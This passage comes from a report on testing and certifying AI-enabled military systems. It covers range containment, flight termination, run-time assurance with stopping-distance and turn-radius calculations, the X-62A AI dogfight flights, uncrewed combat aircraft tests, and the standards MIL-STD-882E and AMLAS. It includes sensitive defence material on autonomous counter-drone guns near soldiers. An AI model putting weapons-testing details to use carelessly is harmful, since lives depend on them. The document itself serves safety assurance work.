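The assumption that the software could output anything answers much of this objection, since it covers behaviour that nobody has predicted. It doesn't cover hazards unrelated to the software's commands, such as a battery fire or a gate left open. For these, the Range Commanders Council has the test team work backwards from harmful outcomes. The team might write down "the truck leaves the course" without knowing why it would. A deep ditch around the course would stop the truck whether its throttle had jammed or its map was wrong. The team then looks for outcomes that no barrier or contingency plan deals with adequately. For each one, they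 can add a plan, change or drop that part of the test, or ask the responsible authority to accept the risk of that outcome.

A safety review can still miss an outcome that nobody imagined. The council tries to make this less likely by having the range examine each flight from several angles, including casualties, property damage and midair collisions, so that one review may catch what another missed. The small number of soldiers and the short duration of the event also limit the harm from causes that aren't on any list. This is a modest defense, but it fits the limited claim that a release makes. It would be much weaker for a thousand trucks in daily use.

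### Software that changed overnight

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that AI updates may arrive within "hours and days, not months and years". A developer might well install a new camera model the evening before the test, and the truck on the course would then differ from the one described in the file.

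If the update changed only the camera model, the soldiers may be in no more danger than before, because the governor, the cut-off and the fence still work and the argument already covered any output from the software. But the developer's word is not enough to establish this, because the same update could have altered the way the truck handles the cut-off signal, or raised a speed limit that everyone had assumed was mechanical. Under the no-changes condition that Sumpter describes, the release also does not cover the updated truck until ATEC has looked at the update.

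A test team can prevent most of this trouble by freezing the software before the event. On the morning of the test, an engineer can compute a hash of the installed files, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone has altered them. If the hash doesn't match the one on file, the truck stays parked until ATEC has decided whether to amend the release. The check takes a few minutes and also confirms which version of the software is being tested. Without that information, a record of 40 stops for pedestrians is hard to use.

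### The missing driver

The driver of an ordinary truck will brake for a soldier who steps into the road, even if no engineer thought of that situation. The Department of Defense describes the human operator as an independent layer of safety that autonomy removes. It adds that operators spend years learning to avoid risks, and that putting all of this knowledge into a design is a massive undertaking. A test range can put a person back by assigning a safety monitor who can stop the test. But the monitor may be far away, and may see the danger late or misunderstand what the machine is doing.

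*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) examines a closely related problem, the testing of self-driving cars on public roads with a person ready to take over. It argues that a credible safety case has to show that this supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor deals with failures adequately, and that the car fails in ways a person can supervise. The rate of failures that reach other road users depends on the car's failure rate multiplied by the proportion of failures the supervisor doesn't handle.

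When an autonomous system fails less often, its human supervisor can become more likely to miss the failures that remain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car fails once every 10 hours and an alert supervisor misses one failure in 1,000. One failure then gets past the supervisor every 10,000 hours. After an upgrade, the car fails only once every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor gets bored and misses one failure in five, so a failure gets through every 5,000 hours. The road test is now twice as dangerous, even though the car fails a hundredth as often. Koopman and Osyk conclude that supervision can get harder as the autonomy matures.

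The engineer with the truck's cut-off has an easier job than a supervisor on the road. The test is short, and at 15 km/h the engineer has about 11 seconds to stop a truck heading straight for soldiers 50 metres away. If the soldiers are walking two metres from the truck, it could reach them in half a second. At that distance even an alert engineer is not a believable safeguard, so the safety argument must rely on a faster safeguard or on more distance between the truck and the soldiers.

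### Safety policies written for crewed systems

Precautions that protect people during a test also limit what it can reveal. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to account for the particular risks of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, with the aim of making testing more efficient. Losing a large uncrewed system may be expensive and may disrupt operations, but its failure doesn't threaten human lives in the same way as a crewed system's.

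At the launch of the study in March 2025, Wallin described an autonomous dogfighting program that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had developed. The program beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that many of the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation led the pilots to shut off the autonomy and end the test. The pilots' caution was reasonable, since they were in the aircraft. With nobody aboard and an empty range below, the test team might have let the program finish its manoeuvre and accepted the risk of losing the aircraft.

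The recommendation fits the argument for a release well, as long as a broader policy considers everyone the system could hurt. The cargo truck has no driver, but soldiers may walk beside it, and a policy that relaxed the rules for every uncrewed vehicle would also relax them for tests with soldiers nearby. It would be better to allow more risk to equipment when the test team can keep people out of reach, without loosening the rules that protect people.

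### A gun that aims itself near soldiers

A counter-drone gun has to work near the soldiers it protects, and it can kill at long range. The Army is already testing automated weapons of this kind. DroneXL's *Army Tests Golden Shield Anti-Drone Net at Fort Hood* (2026) describes an April 2026 live-fire test in Texas in which a sensor on one platform identified a drone and passed the data to a weapon on another, which destroyed the drone without a person pulling the trigger. The defence publication Janes reported that Bullfrog, a machine-gun turret the Army wants to fit to vehicles, was due for live testing with soldiers in October 2026. According to UAS Vision, a heavier version fires about 600 rounds a minute, is meant to engage drones up to about 1,500 metres away, and can operate autonomously or semi-autonomously.

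Suppose ATEC must write a release for a similar gun. If its software may produce any output, the gun may fire in any direction its mount allows. Bullets that miss a drone land far away, so the range staff must keep a large area empty, as they would for any machine gun. For the first firings, they can park the vehicle, fit mechanical stops that prevent the gun from turning towards people, and keep everyone behind it. The argument then works as it did for the truck, and the release still needs no evidence about the AI.

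An operator with a cut-off adds little protection against a wrong shot. At 600 rounds a minute, the gun fires 15 rounds in the time an operator takes to react, if that is a second and a half. Mechanical stops also have limits, because they restrict the gun's direction only relative to the vehicle. When the vehicle turns, the directions in which the gun can fire turn with it, and a soldier who was safe may no longer be. The Department of War's *Army Armaments Center Develops New Counter-UAS Capability* describes software for shooting at drones from a moving vehicle, which the Army tested at Aberdeen Proving Ground in June 2026.

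The safety argument is harder to make when the Army wants to know whether the gun can protect a platoon spread out around it. Drones may approach from any side and fly low over the soldiers. Suppose the muzzle is 2 metres above the ground, a soldier 1.8 metres tall stands 50 metres away, and a drone is flying 10 metres up in the same direction, 400 metres from the gun. The line of fire passes 1.2 metres above the soldier's head. If the gun aims about 1.4 degrees too low, it will hit him. Stops that kept the gun from hitting him would also keep it from shooting at the drone. Containment therefore can't show that the gun is safe here, and the soldier's life may depend on where the software aims and on whether it mistakes him for a target.

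The release therefore needs some evidence about the AI, though much less than a decision to field the gun would. A gun that misses nine drones in ten may be safe enough for the event if its misses all go high, but even one miss in 100 is too many if that shot goes towards a person. The official needs evidence that, in the conditions of this event, the gun holds its fire when a person is too close to the line of fire, doesn't select people as targets, and keeps its aiming errors well within the margin.

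The program can collect this evidence without going round in a circle if it runs the tests in an order that never exposes people to the behaviour under test:

1. With the gun physically unable to fire, soldiers move around it while drones fly overhead. Engineers record where it points each time it would have fired.
2. With live ammunition, dummies take the soldiers' places and all staff stay under cover outside the danger area.
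3. Soldiers take up positions around the gun only if the earlier results are good enough. An operator has to approve every burst, and a separate device blocks the trigger whenever the barrel points too close to a soldier's known position.

Tests in which the gun doesn't fire can't show how recoil disturbs its aim, and tests with dummies can't show how the system handles people running for cover. The blocking device depends on accurate information about where the soldiers are. An overnight update is also far more serious than it was for the truck, because the results from the first two steps apply only to the software version tested. The team would have to repeat at least some of the work before anyone stood in front of the gun again.

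The Range Commanders Council allows a qualitative judgment when a range can't fully contain a hazard, provided the authority understands the limits of the analysis and accepts the remaining risk. If there is no compelling need for the data, the council's rule is to avoid the test. For the gun, the official should ask what could be learned with soldiers in the line of fire that couldn't be learned with dummies on remote-controlled carts. Testers might learn whether real people's movements confuse the tracking software, but they could learn much of that in the first step, when the gun cannot fire. If the only remaining reason to use soldiers is a more realistic demonstration, they should stay out of the line of fire.

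## Safeguards that do not depend on the AI

Soldiers can take part in a test of an untrusted machine because safeguards that do not depend on its AI protect them. Some safeguards keep people and the machine apart, and others stop the machine or limit what the AI's software can affect. Run-time assurance, a more elaborate safeguard, checks the AI's commands during operation and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when the machine gets too close to a limit.

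### Cleared areas, boundaries and flight termination

Range staff first work out where the machine, its debris or its ammunition could go. They then clear that area and watch it until the test ends. For the truck, that area might be the fenced course and a strip of ground beyond the fence. A drone needs far more room. If its engine fails 1,000 metres up and it glides 10 metres forward for every metre it drops, it could land anywhere within 10 kilometres.

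A flight termination system can make that area much smaller. It usually has its own radio receiver and battery, and on command it cuts the engine, forces the drone into a dive or breaks it up. A safety officer tracks the drone and sends the command if it heads for the edge of the cleared area. If the drone was flying at 50 metres per second and then fell freely, it would land about 700 metres further on, ignoring wind and air resistance. The officer needs to know where the drone is, but not why its software went wrong. But termination usually destroys the drone, and it is safe only if nobody is underneath.

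A geofence is a boundary on a map that the machine must not cross. Like the truck's speed limit, it is no use as a safeguard if the AI software enforces it, so a separate device with its own satellite receiver has to cut the engine at the boundary. The boundary has to lie well inside the cleared area, because the truck will keep rolling after the engine stops.

### A person with a stop control

A safety pilot on board, or a remote operator with a stop control, can respond to problems nobody planned for. The stop control has to bypass the AI. If it only sends a request to the computer that runs the camera software, a crash of that computer disables the control too.

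A safety pilot can bring the aircraft home, whereas a termination system loses it. But the pilot is then one more person at risk.

### Code isolation

Code isolation means separating safety-critical software from other software, so that a fault or change in one does not affect the other. The Department of Defense recommends developing the two on separate platforms. Testers can then test changes to the safety-critical software thoroughly and other changes more briefly. Isolation costs more at the start and requires a modular design.

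On the truck, the program that receives the cut-off signal and applies the brakes would run separately from the camera software, and the camera team would not be able to change it. This way, an overnight update to the camera model could not break the cut-off.

Isolation does not make the AI's commands safe. If the camera software reports a clear road and the brake program is designed to rely on that report, the truck may hit someone while both programs are working as their developers intended. The camera software is then safety-critical too, even if it runs on a separate computer.

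### Run-time assurance

The department describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, meaning that it always responds to the same inputs in the same way. It has four parts:

1. The monitor measures the machine's state many times a second. For the truck, this might be its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. The safe set contains every state from which the machine can still avoid harm. A truck driving at 30 km/h is in the set if the obstacle is 40 metres ahead, but not if it is 5 metres ahead.
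3. The switching condition is the rule for taking control away from the AI. It has to trigger while the truck is still in the safe set, because after that no controller can prevent the collision.
4. The backup controller carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already tested. The truck's backup applies the brakes and holds them.

The switching condition for the truck follows from its stopping distance:

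distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the truck is driving at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. The monitor and brakes together take half a second to react, and on dry ground the truck slows by 2.9 metres per second every second. It travels about 4 metres before the brakes start to work and another 12 while braking, so the monitor must act when the obstacle is at least 16 metres away. Engineers would add a margin to this distance.

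Suppose the radar's measurements reach the monitor 0.3 seconds late. The truck moves 2.5 metres in that time, so the monitor has to act at about 19 metres. If the engineers overlook the delay and leave the limit at 16 metres, the truck will hit the obstacle at about 14 km/h, even though the monitor and the backup controller both work as designed.

Poor ground can add more than a sensor delay to the distance at which the monitor must act. The table gives this distance, assuming that wet grass halves the truck's deceleration.

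| Speed | Dry ground | Dry ground, radar 0.3 seconds late | Wet grass, no radar delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 5 m | 6 m | 8 m |
| 30 km/h | 16 m | 19 m | 28 m |
| 60 km/h | 56 m | 61 m | 104 m |

The monitor can protect only people whom its sensor detects in time. If the delayed radar detects a person reliably only within 12 metres, the truck must stay below about 23 km/h, even on dry ground. If a soldier steps out from behind a wall 5 metres ahead, the truck leaves the safe set at once, whatever the AI was doing. The engineers still need to prove that the radar detects people, though they no longer need to prove this for the camera software.

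### A backup turn in flight

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup manoeuvre might be a level turn. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius of such a turn as V² ÷ (g × tan φ), where V is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.35 kilometres. An aircraft heading straight for a geofence, with a one-second delay before it turns, must therefore start responding about 2.55 kilometres away. If its position report is half a second old, it needs another 100 metres. A 75-degree bank would cut the radius to about 1.1 kilometres, but everyone on board would feel nearly 4 g.

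For more complicated manoeuvres, the monitor can use a model of the aircraft to predict what would happen if the backup took over now. Singletary and colleagues calculate the safety margin for a state x as follows:

h_I(x) = the smaller of h_b(φ_b(T, x)) and the lowest value of h(φ_b(θ, x)) for θ between 0 and T

The state predicted θ seconds after the backup manoeuvre begins is φ_b(θ, x). The function h measures the distance from the nearest limit and is negative if the aircraft has crossed it. The function h_b is zero or more if, after T seconds, the aircraft has reached a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely. The state x is in the safe set when h_I(x) is zero or more.

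The Guardrails system blends the pilot's commands with the backup's instead of switching abruptly between them. It multiplies the pilot's command by 1 − λ and the backup's by λ, then adds them. The weight λ is close to 0 far inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the edge.

In September 2024, the team flew Guardrails on five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A test pilot deliberately flew a modified F-16 towards an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them at all 14 test points. The aircraft exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. It also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The model represented the aircraft as a single point and did not include wind, so the mathematical guarantee depends on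 how closely the real aircraft matches the model.

Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these flights. A pilot trying to break the limits is a good substitute for a faulty AI, but an AI might change its commands faster or try combinations the pilot did not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes run-time assurance overriding a neural network, though only in simulation.

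The Department of Defense warns that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The monitor also needs computing power and must itself be verified. That verification still takes considerable work, but the monitor is smaller and more predictable than the AI software.

### Independence and shared causes

A safeguard is independent of the AI if no single fault can both make the AI dangerous and disable the safeguard. This usually requires separate sensors, power, processors and software. The truck's monitor would have its own radar, battery and computer, and its program would share no code with the camera software.

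A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several protections at once. If the camera software and the monitor both used the front camera, mud on the lens would make both fail. Jamming could cause errors in both the truck's navigation and its geofence if they relied on satellite positioning. Two programs on one processor may freeze together even if their code is very different.

People can also cause the AI and its monitor to fail together. For example, one engineer might give the same wrong braking figure to the team that trains the AI and the team that writes the monitor. Even rare shared failures can cancel much of the benefit of a second safeguard.

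Complete independence is seldom possible, because the AI and the monitor both need the truck's brakes. Engineers can identify everything each safeguard relies on, then test the shared parts more thoroughly or duplicate them. They can also unplug the AI's computer while the truck is moving on an empty course and check that the cut-off still works. Even a completely separate cut-off can fail, for example if its battery is flat.

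### AI pilots in the X-62A

The aircraft in the Guardrails tests was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Its simulation system makes it handle like other aircraft, according to Airforce Technology, a trade news site. A second system, made by Lockheed Martin, sends the aircraft's current state to experimental software and converts the software's commands into ones the aircraft can carry out.

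The X-62A's main automatic safeguard is a set of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves.

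AI software first flew the aircraft in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights that month, split between its own program and a DARPA program, all against simulated opponents. Engineers could swap one program's AI for the other's in minutes, and could update an AI and fly it again within hours. The laboratory credits the safety trips for this speed.

DARPA's program made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reported for the Air Force that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. At an average of more than 4,700 lines per flight, a process that required proof of the AI's safety before each flight could hardly have kept up.

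In September 2023, the AI flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with the two aircraft approaching nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is a little over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

Kohler says that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but does not say how many automatic trips there were. Wallin describes pilots ending tests after novel AI manoeuvres, but this may have happened on other flights. The Pentagon had not disclosed who won the dogfights when DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) appeared. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, had said that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed combat,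 but did not say whether he meant these flights.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The safety trips and the pilots make that claim believable for hazards such as excessive g or loss of control. They are less able to rule out a collision with the other F-16, because a safety pilot has little time to act at close range. The team therefore also trained the AI to avoid collisions and follow combat training rules, and tested whether it did. The Pentagon said, according to DefenseScoop, that the work came "in advance of formal verification methods".

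The flights showed that a test team could safely let unproven software fly a fighter and change that software quickly. Because safety trips and pilots protected every flight, the results do not establish that the software would have been safe without them. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, and that its missions were limited to air combat.

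The school still kept a safety pilot on board. On 3 May 2024 the AI flew Kendall against a simulated threat, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to FlightGlobal. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes later flights in which students at the school helped define the threats and judge the AI's decisions.

### Combat aircraft with nobody on board

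Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. Because they carry no safety pilot, their tests depend more on clear airspace, remote control and automatic safeguards. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025, and Anduril first flew its YFQ-44A that October. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that the company emphasised the aircraft's semi-autonomous piloting.

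General Atomics later flew the YFQ-42A for more than four hours with autonomy software from Collins Aerospace. An operator switched on the autonomy from a ground station and sent mission instructions, according to Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*.

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airfield in California. Nobody was hurt. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company blamed the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and resumed flights after changing the software. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design.

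None of these accounts attributes the loss of the aircraft to a learned component. Engineers might choose an autopilot as a trusted backup controller, yet this one caused the loss. A backup therefore needs its own record of testing, even if it contains no AI. Geekweek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie* reports that the company said its safety procedures and safeguards had worked as intended. That is a fair claim about protecting people, even though the aircraft was destroyed.

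The tests have since become more realistic:

- In July 2026, the Air Force took the YFQ-44A into a multi-day exercise in Nevada, where it flew in the same airspace as crewed aircraft. Ground crews practised loading inert missiles, and the service's operational testers collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026).
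- By September, General Atomics' aircraft was flying with crewed fighters, as Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reported.
- In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, and its software chose how to carry them out. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* relays the Air Force's statement that the jet performed dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.
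- The same month, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A made what Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, described as its first fully autonomous flight.
- In December, Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported that a YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile in an Air Force test.

These milestones are weak evidence about the autonomy unless one also knows what would have happened if the autonomy had failed. A formation flight with wide separation and a remote pilot ready to take over requires much less of the software than the same flight without those safeguards.

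### Which safeguards can go into service

The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready, semi-autonomous aircraft by 2032. Few of the range's protections can go with them.

| Safeguard | On the range | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared hazard area | Staff keep everyone out | Seldom possible around soldiers or civilians |
| Geofence | Lies inside the cleared area | Can remain, but there may be people inside it |
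| Flight termination | The aircraft falls on empty ground | May endanger people below, and an enemy may try to jam or imitate the command |
| Safety pilot or stop-control operator | Watches one machine for a short time | May have other work, several machines or a poor radio link |
| Code isolation | Protects other safeguards from AI updates | Can remain as part of the design |
| Run-time assurance | Has other safeguards behind it | Can remain if its sensors and backup manoeuvre suit the place |

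Crewed aircraft already use some automatic safeguards. Singletary and colleagues describe a ground-collision system that predicts when a jet is about to hit the terrain, then levels the wings and pulls up. A similar system could supervise an AI pilot.

Human intervention is harder to keep as a safeguard. Kendall argued that a person who tries to intervene in air combat will lose, because even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. If the Air Force accepts this argument, it can't count on a human supervisor to correct the AI in a dogfight.

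Backup manoeuvres may also stop being safe in the field. Braking to a halt works well on a closed course but could leave the truck blocking a road under fire. Engineers may need several backups and a reliable way to choose between them, which would make the trusted part of the system more complicated.

In service, the monitor may also have to recognise when the system has left its operating limits. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difficulty with software that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the limits of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is within them, but the software may have seen too few examples to learn it. Similarly, a satellite receiver can detect when the truck has crossed a boundary on the map, but not when the dust is unlike anything in the system's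 training images. If engineers use another learned model to detect unfamiliar conditions, they need evidence that it works too.

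## The argument for certification for deployment

Once deployed, the truck loses most of the range's protections, so the argument for certifying it has to rest mostly on the truck itself. The release covered one truck for one morning, whereas certification might cover 400 trucks, all version 5.0, for the 15 years the Army expects to own them. The claim might be that the Army accepts the residual risk of ordinary transport companies using these trucks on roads and tracks, by day and night and in rain.

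This claim is partly a matter of fact and partly a decision. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the definition of acceptable risk in MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard, as risk that "the appropriate acceptance authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Evidence can show how often the truck is likely to hit someone, but an official has to decide whether that is rare enough to field it.

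### Six premises and their evidence

| Premise | Where the evidence comes from | What could make it false for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| The program has specified operating limits that match real use | Plans for using the truck, observation of exercises | Units drive it through woods that the limits exclude |
| The AI component meets its safety requirements throughout those limits | Model tests, simulation, range trials | The camera software misses soldiers lying down at night |
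| The tests represent those limits | Data records, test plans, comparisons of simulation with range results | Nearly all the test images come from one dry training area |
| Operators can supervise the truck as the design assumes | Operational tests, training records | A soldier responsible for three trucks notices a problem too late |
| Every fielded copy matches the tested one | Factory inspections, configuration audits, maintenance records | A workshop refits a camera at the wrong angle |
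| The right authority has accepted the remaining risk | Signed risk acceptances that cite the evidence above | The program manager signed for a risk that was really High |

The official who wrote the safety release could assume that the AI might output anything. For certification, the program has to show that the AI component behaves well. Good test results are not enough, because the software may have passed only the tests that somebody thought to run. The program therefore also needs evidence that the tests represent real use, mostly from records of where and how the team collected its data.

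Once range trials have shown that the simulated camera and the real one respond alike, simulation can cover situations too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a parked vehicle. Operational tests are the main source of evidence about supervision, because engineers who helped build the truck are not representative of tired soldiers with other duties.

Maintenance is easy to forget in an argument about AI. If a workshop refits the camera 2 degrees off to one side, the model is unchanged and all its test results are still correct, but the software will place a person 30 metres away about a metre from where they really are. That could be enough for the truck's computer to place a soldier safely on the verge when the soldier is actually in the truck's path.

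Strength in one premise for certification can seldom make up for weakness in another, whereas on the range a good fence could make up for bad software. Well-trained operators don't help much if they have half a second to act, and an excellent model is no use on a truck with a misaligned camera.

### Safe, suitable and supportable

In the US Army, this argument ends in the materiel release, with its three findings that the equipment is safe, suitable and supportable. In the file that Werner describes, part of the safety argument falls under the second and third findings. Suitability covers the configuration audits that compare the built truck with its design, and supportability covers the training assessment and the software maintenance plan. A board that treats these two findings as paperwork about cost and convenience may miss a premise of the safety finding.

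Army engineers have proposed several additions to this file for AI-enabled systems. One of the two contractors that Werner's centre hired worked on templates for data cards and model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a data set or a trained model. The other worked on measurements, which Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, describe in more detail. They list six measures of data quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

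- consistent representation, or whether the data use one name for one thing
- completeness, the share of values that are present
- feature accuracy, or how close the recorded inputs are to their true values
- target accuracy, the same for the labels that the model learns to predict
- uniqueness, the share of samples that are not duplicates
- balance, or how evenly the samples divide among the classes.

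A set of 10,000 different, correctly labelled photographs, half of them with a standing soldier, could do well on all six measures and still contain nobody lying down. The measures describe how clean the data are, so a program needs separate evidence that the data resemble what the truck will encounter. According to research the paper cites, such measures are useful but insufficient because the effect of a defect depends on the task. The contractors therefore also wrote procedures for degrading data by a chosen amount, so that a team can see how the model's performance falls.

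Two of the proposed tools look for weaknesses in the trained model. A robustness score measures the smallest change to an input that makes the model classify it differently. The engineers adapted it to measure the distance between chosen classes that would be especially dangerous to confuse, such as "person" and "bush" for the truck. The other tool, falsification, uses an optimisation program to search for inputs that make the model break a safety rule. The contractors tried it on an open-source neural network that drives a simulated car behind a lead car. One search found cases in which the model would turn when it should go straight, but the simulation could not produce those cases. Further searches found manoeuvres by the lead car that made the model run into it, and others that made the model leave the road.

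A collision found in this way is more informative to a release board than another 1,000 uneventful runs. The board still has to ask how likely the manoeuvre is in real use, because the search doesn't measure that.

The same paper suggests taking the weights in the "safety score" from the severity ratings in MIL-STD-882E, which would make the score depend less on one expert's opinion. None of these tools is yet a standard part of the file. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the Army's aviation and missile command, Mutuel considers the current safety requirements for materiel release probably unsuited to AI.

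### How MIL-STD-882E sets the rigour for software

The standard handles software differently from hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a brake pump fails by running many pumps until they wear out. Software doesn't wear out, and the standard, in a passage that LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, reproduces, explains that its reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Engineers look instead at how much harm the software could do and how much control it has. A briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association, sets out the steps:

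1. The engineers start with a hazard and the severity of the mishap it could cause.
2. They place the software in one of five control categories. The highest is for software with autonomous control over the hazard.
3. They combine severity and control into a criticality index, which fixes the level of rigour, meaning the set of analyses and tests that the software needs.
4. If they complete those tasks, they use the results to reassess the risk. If they don't, the standard assigns a risk level according to the index.

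Suppose the camera software alone decides whether the truck brakes. A fatal collision is catastrophic, so the software needs the highest level of rigour, and engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and then test it in depth. An independent radar brake that can intervene in time would give the camera software less control over the hazard and could lower the level of rigour required. Programs therefore have an incentive to add safeguards that don't depend on the AI, which is sensible for learned software too.

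The required tasks can miss failures caused by training data. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a similar scheme in the car standard ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable if developers work rigorously enough. This is reasonable when most failures come from mistakes that a careful reader could find in the requirements or the code. But the camera software could miss a soldier on the ground because of a gap in its training images, and a team could finish every code review on the list without finding that gap.

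Werner and colleagues describe the aim of these tasks as a fully deterministic product. A model with frozen parameters may well be deterministic, giving the same output each time it receives the same image, but reviewers cannot tell what that output will be by reading the model. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), on certification in civil industries, concludes that learned software should not be treated as classical software, and points to the statistical reasoning that machine learning requires.

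One response is to keep the levels and change the tasks. Werner and colleagues would extend rigour to the data. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes 14 tasks by the Navy engineer Bruce Nagy. They run from requirements to testing and give developers questions to answer about an AI function. Mutuel's office has begun to rewrite its software safety regulation along similar lines.

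The standard has been slower to change. According to Green, a draft of its next edition, 882F, existed in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft's criticality matrix for AI was unfinished. The Pentagon set up a joint working group that year, and DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that its technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group had not yet recommended whether to revise the standard, replace it with a non-government one, or combine the two. Change 1, which the Air Force published in September 2023, dealt with harm to civilians.

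AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for acquisition staff, says that programs must assess hazards from AI as part of the system safety process. This requirement puts AI within the standard's scope but doesn't supply the missing AI-specific tasks. AEDC's rules of May 2026 still cite 882E, and the Pentagon does not seem to have issued an 882F. A program that needs such tasks must agree on them with its own safety authority.

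### From a hazard to a test result

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give a method for doing what the code review can't. The method has six stages, each with a template for its argument, and produces a safety case for one learned component. It is mainly for models that finish learning before use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence in the AMLAS process. The truck's camera software can illustrate the same stages, using invented figures.

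In scoping, the team starts with the hazard that the moving truck hits a person in its path. Suppose the safety engineers allow the truck to fail to brake in time in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with such a person. Either the camera software or a separate radar can apply the brakes. If the radar misses 1 person in 10, and the two fail independently, the camera software can miss at most 1 in 100. AMLAS allows a looser requirement like this for the learned part when a part that isn't learned provides the backup. AMLAS takes the 1 in 1,000 figure as given, so the safety case for the whole truck has to justify it.

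**Safety requirements for the model.** "Detect people" is too vague to test. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. They require the box the software draws around each pedestrian to be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The software must also find people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and do so whatever their pose. The truck needs 28 metres to stop from 30 km/h on wet grass, so its engineers might require the software to report a person between 35 and 28 metres away in at least 99 per cent of approaches, by day and by night, whether the person is standing or lying down. Domain experts then review whether a truck that met this requirement would be safe. An omission, such as soldiers lying on the ground, is easier to fix at this stage than later.

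The team specifies what the model's data must contain before collecting them, so that it can check for gaps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations, and a systematic check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Complete coverage is usually impossible, so the team has to record what is missing and argue that it doesn't matter. The data go into three sets: one for building the model, one for testing it during development, and one for verification, which the developers never see.

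In the learning stage, the developers train several models, compare them on their own test data and log the reasons for their choices. One model might miss fewer people while another stops less often for bushes, so the choice between them affects safety as well as convenience.

**Verification.** Testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers now use the hidden data, which they have gathered with the aim of making the model fail. For the truck, the results might be:

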